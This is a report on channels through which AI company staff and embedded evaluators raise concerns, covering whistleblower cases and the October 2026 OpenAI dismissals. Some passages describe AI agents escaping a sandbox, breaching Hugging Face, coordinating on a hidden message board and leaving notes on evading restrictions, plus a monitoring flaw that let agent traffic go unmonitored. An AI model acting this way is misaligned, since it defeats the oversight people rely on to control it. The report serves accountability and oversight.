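# Reporting channels from AI company staff and embedded evaluators to outside committees

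## What these reporting channels are and who uses them

A reporting channel is an agreed way for someone who sees illegal or dangerous conduct inside an organisation to report it to a person or body with the power to act. Companies in many industries have such channels for fraud or harassment. Reporting is harder at companies that train advanced AI models because the conduct is often technical and secret, and since 2026 some of the people who might witness it have worked for a different organisation.

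*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outside evaluator who discovers that a company's monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by its AI agents, although the company had publicly vouched for the system. If the company gave the same assurance to a regulator or to investors, it may have broken the law. An employee could just as easily make this discovery. Either person could tell the head of the monitoring team, the general counsel or the chief executive, but all three work for the company, and any of them may have approved the assurance. A dedicated hotline may not help. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that reports under OpenAI's published policy went through the company's legal team, which would also have to answer such an allegation on the company's behalf.

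### The main terms

In this report, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier AI models (the most capable of their time). A reporter is an employee, contractor or evaluator who raises a concern, not a journalist. An embedded evaluator works for an outside body, the evaluation organisation, but assesses a developer from within, usually in the developer's offices and with access close to an employee's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and Apollo Research are both evaluation organisations.

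Internal reporting goes to someone inside the developer, such as a manager, a compliance officer or the board, while external reporting goes to someone the developer does not control, such as a regulator. A committee can be either internal or external. A board committee is internal because it consists of the developer's own directors, who are independent of management but still part of the company. An external committee is a body that receives reports and whose members the developer does not appoint, pay or remove. Charnock and colleagues give a board of directors as an example of an independent oversight body, and a board may be independent of the chief executive. It is much less independent when it approved the conduct being reported, or when exposure would hurt the company that the directors serve.

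Escalation means passing a concern to a higher or more independent recipient when the first does not resolve it. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids punishing someone for making. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, loss of equity and legal threats. Protection depends on who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it. For example, the law may protect an employee who writes to a public authority but not a contractor who posts the same words online.

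### How evaluators came to work inside developers

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, through the same kind of interface customers use. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR acknowledged that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude provided little oversight, describing it as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. Evaluators working this way saw a model's answers but very little of the company, so they had little conduct to report.

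In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One finding was that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

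The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when models under internal test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They could not query the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

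On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models pursue what their developers intend) during and after training. Amodei wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, and he argued that nobody could verify a promise to do so without people inside the companies. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X the same day that employee-like access for independent evaluators was "a great idea, and we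 will do the same". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces the post.

Neither promise amounted to a reporting channel. Amodei's job description includes reporting incidents but doesn't specify who receives the reports, and Altman's post didn't define the access or the evaluators' duties.

The two companies also carried out their promises differently. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff were embedded at the company. OpenAI began with a list of priorities and principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list included time for the company to fix problems before findings were published. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: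 Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It tied the programme to an accord that OpenAI and other developers had signed at the White House.

Several safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell well short of what Altman had said. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Evaluators with this assignment study models and monitoring tools, so if they find a breach of law, it will be by accident. They will have even more need of somewhere to report it because it falls outside the work they agreed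 to do.

### How an employee's position differs from an evaluator's

An employee has a contract with the developer. Most OpenAI staff work at will, as Transformer noted, so the company can dismiss them at any time without showing cause. An embedded evaluator has a contract with the evaluation organisation, which has an agreement with the developer. The developer therefore cannot dismiss an evaluator, but it chooses which organisations to admit, and in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members.

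Pay also differs, as developers pay their staff partly in equity, which can be worth far more than the salary and gives the company leverage over them even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI in effect made departing employees choose between their vested equity and the freedom to criticise the company, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

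Evaluators have different arrangements with AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no fee from AI companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it does receive free computing and early access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

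"Employee-like" access covers a wide range. METR's six people at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as closed to them. The exclusion of privileged material matters for reporting because companies send suspected breaches of law to their lawyers. Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

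OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo Research's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Employees often learn that something is wrong by overhearing it or reading it in a thread, but evaluators under these terms would mostly have to wait for an approved contact to tell them.

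An employee who reports a concern risks their job, future payouts and their reputation among a handful of employers. An evaluator risks losing access for their whole organisation, whose research may depend on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. The field is also small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in the same article. An evaluator known for breaking confidences could therefore run out of employers quickly. Evaluators also cannot count on the laws that protect staff. California's SB 53, for instance, defines "employee" more narrowly than the bill the state's governor vetoed a year earlier.

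Evaluators may also have fewer people to consult about what they know. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps a worried evaluator from getting a second opinion from some of the colleagues they would naturally ask.

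Charnock and colleagues expect that employees will tell on-site evaluators things they would never put through a formal channel, including concerns they have not raised with management. An evaluator can therefore receive a report without asking for one, and may then have to pass it on. Employees have reason to be careful in these conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The company denied that raising concerns had anything to do with the dismissals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, while the three warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risk.

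### Three things that are easily mistaken for a reporting channel

The right to publish an assessment is a real safeguard, but it does not replace a reporting channel. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. A published assessment covers an agreed subject and reaches everyone at once when the work is complete. A concern about misconduct can arise at any time, may name individuals and may be wrong, so it should go first to a recipient who can investigate in confidence.

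Publication terms can also keep important evidence out of a report. Apollo Research may not publish anything based on what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had falsified a safety record, and Apollo could not prove it independently, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the published report by refusing to attest to it.

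Reporting channels can also be confused with a developer's legal duty to report. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The duty falls on the company, and company staff decide what goes into the summary. A reporting channel is most useful when the company has filed no summary or a false one. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may also acquire a duty to report because of what they learn, or that a court may order them to hand over their records, much as a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

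Speaking to journalists is the third, and people often do it when a channel has failed. In Transformer's article, a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that they usually raise the concern informally, generally more than once, then try the official route, and only then approach the press. A journalist can create public pressure but cannot order a developer to produce documents or stop a training run. Disclosure to the press is also the outcome a company can control least, so even reluctant managers have some reason to want a channel that works.

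### The choices in designing a channel

Anyone who sets up a channel has to decide first what it will accept. Reports of lawbreaking clearly belong, but much of what worries people inside developers breaks no law. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that conventional protections, built around violations of existing law, might not easily cover someone who warns of an existential risk from AI. But a channel that accepts every safety worry will fill with ordinary research disagreements.

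Charnock and colleagues recommend sending routine findings to a named senior employee and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would add a government body for cases where everything else has failed. Their examples of oversight bodies are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anyone designing a reporting channel would need to check who appoints and who can remove the members of each.

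Which laws protect a reporter depends on who receives the report and what it is about, so the channel's designer has to work out which laws apply before promising anyone protection. Reporting could breach an evaluator's contract if its confidentiality clause makes no exception for the channel, and an evaluator whom no statute covers would have only that contract to rely on.

Whoever sets up a channel then has to decide who reads a report first, how they test it without exposing the reporter, and what they can do if the developer refuses to hand over records. The last choice is how to tell whether the channel works. A lack of reports is poor evidence, since it could mean either that there is no misconduct or that staff don't trust the channel. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants developers to publish how often people use their internal channels and how each case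 ended. As of December 2025, OpenAI, then the only major developer with a public policy, had not committed to doing so.

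## How AI company employees have raised concerns, and what happened to them

The best-documented cases come from Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. In most, the evidence is the employee's account and a short company statement, and documents support only a few points.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, raised a concern through several channels. At the start of December 2023, he found what he believed was a way around some safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. On 1 December he reported it to his managers, who also directed him to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. Microsoft closed the case the same day. In the reply, which Jones shared with GeekWire, the team said that it monitored threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts,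 that his report seemed to affect neither, and that he should try OpenAI's website.

Jones filed a report there on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers he had done so. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately, and that an explanation would follow by email. Jones deleted it. He says the explanation never came, although he asked for it repeatedly over the next month. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and in March 2024 Jones still did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on.

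On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general, and he later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. He also kept raising his concerns inside Microsoft, where his post to an internal channel of senior leaders drew more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to the environmental, social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board.

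In December he had reported a technique for defeating the filters, but by March he was mainly objecting to harmful images that Copilot Designer produced from innocent requests. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes returned a sexualised picture of a woman. He had asked management to withdraw the product and, when it refused, to add warnings and raise the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

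Jones's letter to the board committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), asked for independent investigations of the legal department's demand and of the decision to keep marketing Copilot Designer without disclosing known risks. It also asked for a review of how Microsoft handled reports about AI. The company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees, and it did not issue tracking numbers or set a deadline for replies. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

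Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and found that Shane Jones's technique did not get past their safety filters. Their response addresses the December report but not the March letters, because the "car accident" images needed no technique. The later concern also has some independent support. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that OpenAI's published documentation for DALL-E 3 had described a similar tendency in an early version of the model, and that CNBC reproduced images like those Jones described.

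O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft also said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones. This is hard to reconcile with the closure message, which suggests that he had used one of those channels on the day he first told his managers.

The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to say more. AIWI found no public sign that either the FTC or Microsoft's board did what he asked. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but it later blocked some of the prompts. Jones kept his job, and OpenAI has since thanked him publicly for finding another flaw.

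His reports failed at intake because Microsoft's security team defined incidents narrowly, the product's owners did not see what the responsible AI office received, and Microsoft could treat the model as OpenAI's problem. A channel for AI concerns needs someone who is responsible for any report that fits no existing category until it reaches the right person.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

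Leopold Aschenbrenner raised a security concern that reached OpenAI's board, and he says he lost his job because of it. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the colleagues and leaders who first read the memo mostly found it helpful.

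A few weeks after he wrote the memo, following what he calls a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy with him. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says the HR representative called it racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

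OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that the firings were over alleged leaks, though it was unclear what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner acknowledges sharing a document with three outside researchers for feedback. He describes it as a brainstorming paper on safety and security measures, and says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He says that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. He did not consider that line sensitive because OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

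He also says that before he was dismissed, a company lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and government involvement, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI gave him further reasons for the dismissal, including that he had not been forthcoming during the investigation. He attributes this to forgetting who he had sent a six-month-old document to.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The Times found that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI.

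The Times treated that breach as the incident behind the memo, but the dates don't match. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. He places the incident some weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already on the staff. Either he meant a different incident or one of the accounts is wrong.

The Transformer headline *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* is slightly stronger than what Aschenbrenner told Patel. He says OpenAI told him that the leak would have brought only a warning if he had not already been warned over the memo. If that is true, the memo helped cause his dismissal even if the leak was a genuine breach. He is relying on his memory of a conversation, and OpenAI's account rests on one sentence from a spokesperson. He concedes that he "ruffled some feathers"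 and could have been more diplomatic.

By his account, the board responded usefully by taking up his concern and questioning management, but it did not protect him afterwards. Keeping his name confidential would have been difficult, because leaders had already read the memo and would have recognised it. The board could still have told management not to punish anyone for writing to a director, and later checked that management had complied.

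### OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo

Aschenbrenner left OpenAI shortly before his first equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Patel that OpenAI offered him the equity anyway, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that he refused. Most people leaving OpenAI, by contrast, had already earned the equity at stake.

OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, an indefinite promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who obtained the agreement, reported that even acknowledging its existence was a breach, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Hasnain quotes a separation letter, published by Vox, that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units.

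Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams. He was concerned that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, so that he could criticise OpenAI later. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth; news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

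Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman promised on X that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI then told former staff that it had not cancelled any units, whether or not they had signed. AIWI says Kokotajlo forfeited his equity, but if OpenAI's statement is accurate, he only risked losing it. The threat could silence people either way, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

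It is less clear what the executives knew. Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents with both men's signatures. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, which stated the threat plainly. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents suggest that Altman did know. They show that he approved papers containing the terms, but he could have signed them without reading every clause.

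OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release. An estimate on LessWrong suggests that more than 500 may have signed. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

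Other developers have done less. The Future of Life Institute's January 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.

Kokotajlo's case concerns the freedom to speak after leaving a company, not a report that failed to reach the right people. Under the clause, former staff could lose money for speaking publicly, the one route that needs nobody's permission. The clause was also secret, so those who had signed could not warn anyone about it. The public learned of it mainly because someone was willing to give up the money.

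### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By 1 July 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees, whose names remain confidential, had filed a formal complaint about the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint sought an investigation of both the agreements and any misconduct they had discouraged people from disclosing. On 1 July his firm sent a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post obtained the letter through a source in Congress and reported it on 13 July.

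KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four objections to the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves, in the firm's view, violated securities law.
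- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward and support whistleblowers.

The consent requirement bears most directly on external reporting, because an employee who followed it would have had to tell OpenAI before reporting to the government, and OpenAI could have refused consent. The waiver mattered because the SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and such a payment might make up for some of the salary and equity that an employee who reports stands to lose.

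The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. It also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC, and to fix what the firm called a culture of secrecy. The firm argued in its letter that OpenAI's promises to reform should not end the matter. It cited the SEC's 2015 sanction of the engineering company KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement, which the SEC imposed even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording.

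The firm's claim that the clauses were illegal remains an allegation. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action. In Congress, five senators wrote to Altman in July, and Senator Grassley, a Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, followed with his own questions on 1 August (Grassley, 2024).

Grassley asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it each time. The answers would have shown whether the consent requirement blocked anyone in practice. He also asked for any revised agreements and for details of SEC investigations. Although the SEC complaint was about contracts, his letter also cited a safety concern. In a Washington Post report, employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date.

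The SEC was independent of OpenAI and had powers to investigate and fine, and the complainants stayed anonymous even after the letter leaked. The weakness of this route was that an SEC complaint has to involve securities law. The agency could examine whether a contract stopped people from reporting, but it does not usually judge whether a company has tested a model properly. The complainants also could not make it announce its decision.

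### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others, proposed a way around these limits on 4 June, a month before the SEC letter. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

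The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements meanwhile left them free to raise those risks only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked advanced AI companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
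2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise such concerns with the public or any of those three recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
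4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

With the fourth commitment, the signatories conceded that people should use an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go directly to the public. This gives a company a reason to build a good channel, since it would prevent some public disclosures.

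The most original part of the "Right to Warn" letter was its second commitment, an anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and an expert organisation. The recipients complement each other: a board can give management orders, a regulator can enforce the law, and an expert organisation can tell whether a technical concern is sound. Because the commitment joins them with "and", a report could go to all three at once, and no single recipient could suppress it. William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should let people address concerns without having to trust the company to handle them alone. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, so a concern can qualify even if no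 law has been broken.

Saunders also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. This matters because a company can call almost anything confidential. Under the letter's terms, someone raising a concern could, as a last resort, publicly describe a failed safety measure, but would still have to protect the company's intellectual property.

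The letter did not name the independent organisation, specify who would pay for it, or require any recipient to investigate or reply. It also did not explain how someone raising a concern could verify that the process was anonymous. Anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few people know about a problem, as Aschenbrenner's memo shows.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and to its new Safety and Security Committee. The letter had asked for a route to regulators and outside experts as well as anonymity. Google did not respond to requests for comment, according to AIWI. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

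Some of the signatories later used other public routes. Saunders testified to the Senate in September 2024. In April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the group without charge, asked a federal court to hear from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In their brief, the former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, Fortune (2025) reported.

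### The resignations of 2026

By 2026 staff were warning about the dangers of AI more openly. In July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, posted a resignation thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

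Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at under 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for avoiding the danger from superintelligence. He later added that Anthropic's risk report rates the danger from present systems as low. The company replied that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Hubinger's posts suggest that at least some Anthropic staff feel able to say such things under their own names, whereas the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously.

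David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent more than three years at the company, where he helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Financial Express. He argued that OpenAI's models had become too powerful for trial and error, but that the company still released systems and strengthened the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

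OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Journalists covering the two resignations did not report whether either man first took his concerns to a manager, a hotline or the board, so their coverage is not evidence that an internal channel failed. Neither man's reported criticism was mainly about lawbreaking. Coxon warned of a danger that many AI researchers and executives already discuss in public, and Robinson wrote that the problem was cultural and lay deeper than "specific rules or new laws".

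A committee would struggle to investigate either complaint in that form. It could more easily investigate specific events, such as a test that a team cut short or a warning that a manager ignored before a launch. Someone who had overseen 12 safety reports would be well placed to know of such events, and a channel might encourage people to report them while the company could still change its plans.

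### Routes and points of failure

| Case | Route | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Managers, internal security system, OpenAI, legislators, board committee, FTC | The security team closed the report as outside its remit; neither the board committee nor the FTC is known to have acted |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Memo to colleagues and leaders, then to board members | By his account, management punished him after the board took up the concern; OpenAI denies this |
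| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Refusal to sign the exit agreement, then public comment | The agreement put a high price on speaking publicly, and its secrecy hid the problem |
| Anonymous OpenAI complaint, 2024 | SEC, with a letter that also reached Congress | The SEC has announced no outcome, and its remit covers securities law rather than AI safety |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Open letter to AI companies | OpenAI pointed to its own hotline and committee rather than the three-recipient process |
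| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, and David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Public resignation | Unknown, since news reports do not mention any earlier internal report |

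## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside evaluators, which in Korbak's case was part of the job. He had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

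### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but some staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In May, models in training began leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages, turning it into an unauthorised message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet, which should not have been possible. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again. They traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

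The agents' activity disabled the software store on 4 July. Responders repaired it over the next two days, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. Agents set up a new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

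Some people at OpenAI had therefore known about the board for almost six weeks when the leaders who needed the information were deciding what to do. In its account of May, OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the board or say whom the team told.

Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that evaluations moved fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

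On 10 August, House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions about what had happened, due in two weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Representative Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the request, judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered openly enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began an investigation on 10 September. OpenAI's spokesperson replied by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI's account is still the main public evidence of what staff knew.

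Nothing in that account suggests that anyone deliberately hid the board. The people who saw it seem to have treated it as a local problem, much as Microsoft's security team had treated Shane Jones's report. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It has promised a protocol that sets out which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause or stop the activity. It covers warnings from employees and automated monitors, but passes them between OpenAI's own teams. An engineer whose on-call colleague says to carry on would also need a way to raise the concern with someone above that colleague.

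### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

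OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. These limits excluded most of the reporting failure. The May sighting came before the start date. The decision of 27 June fell within the dates, but judging it would have meant judging OpenAI's response, which was outside the scope.

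The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought that episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express. The Times also reported that the evaluators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

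OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement, but METR could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR acknowledged in a footnote that wanting to stay on good terms with companies, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, had affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions.

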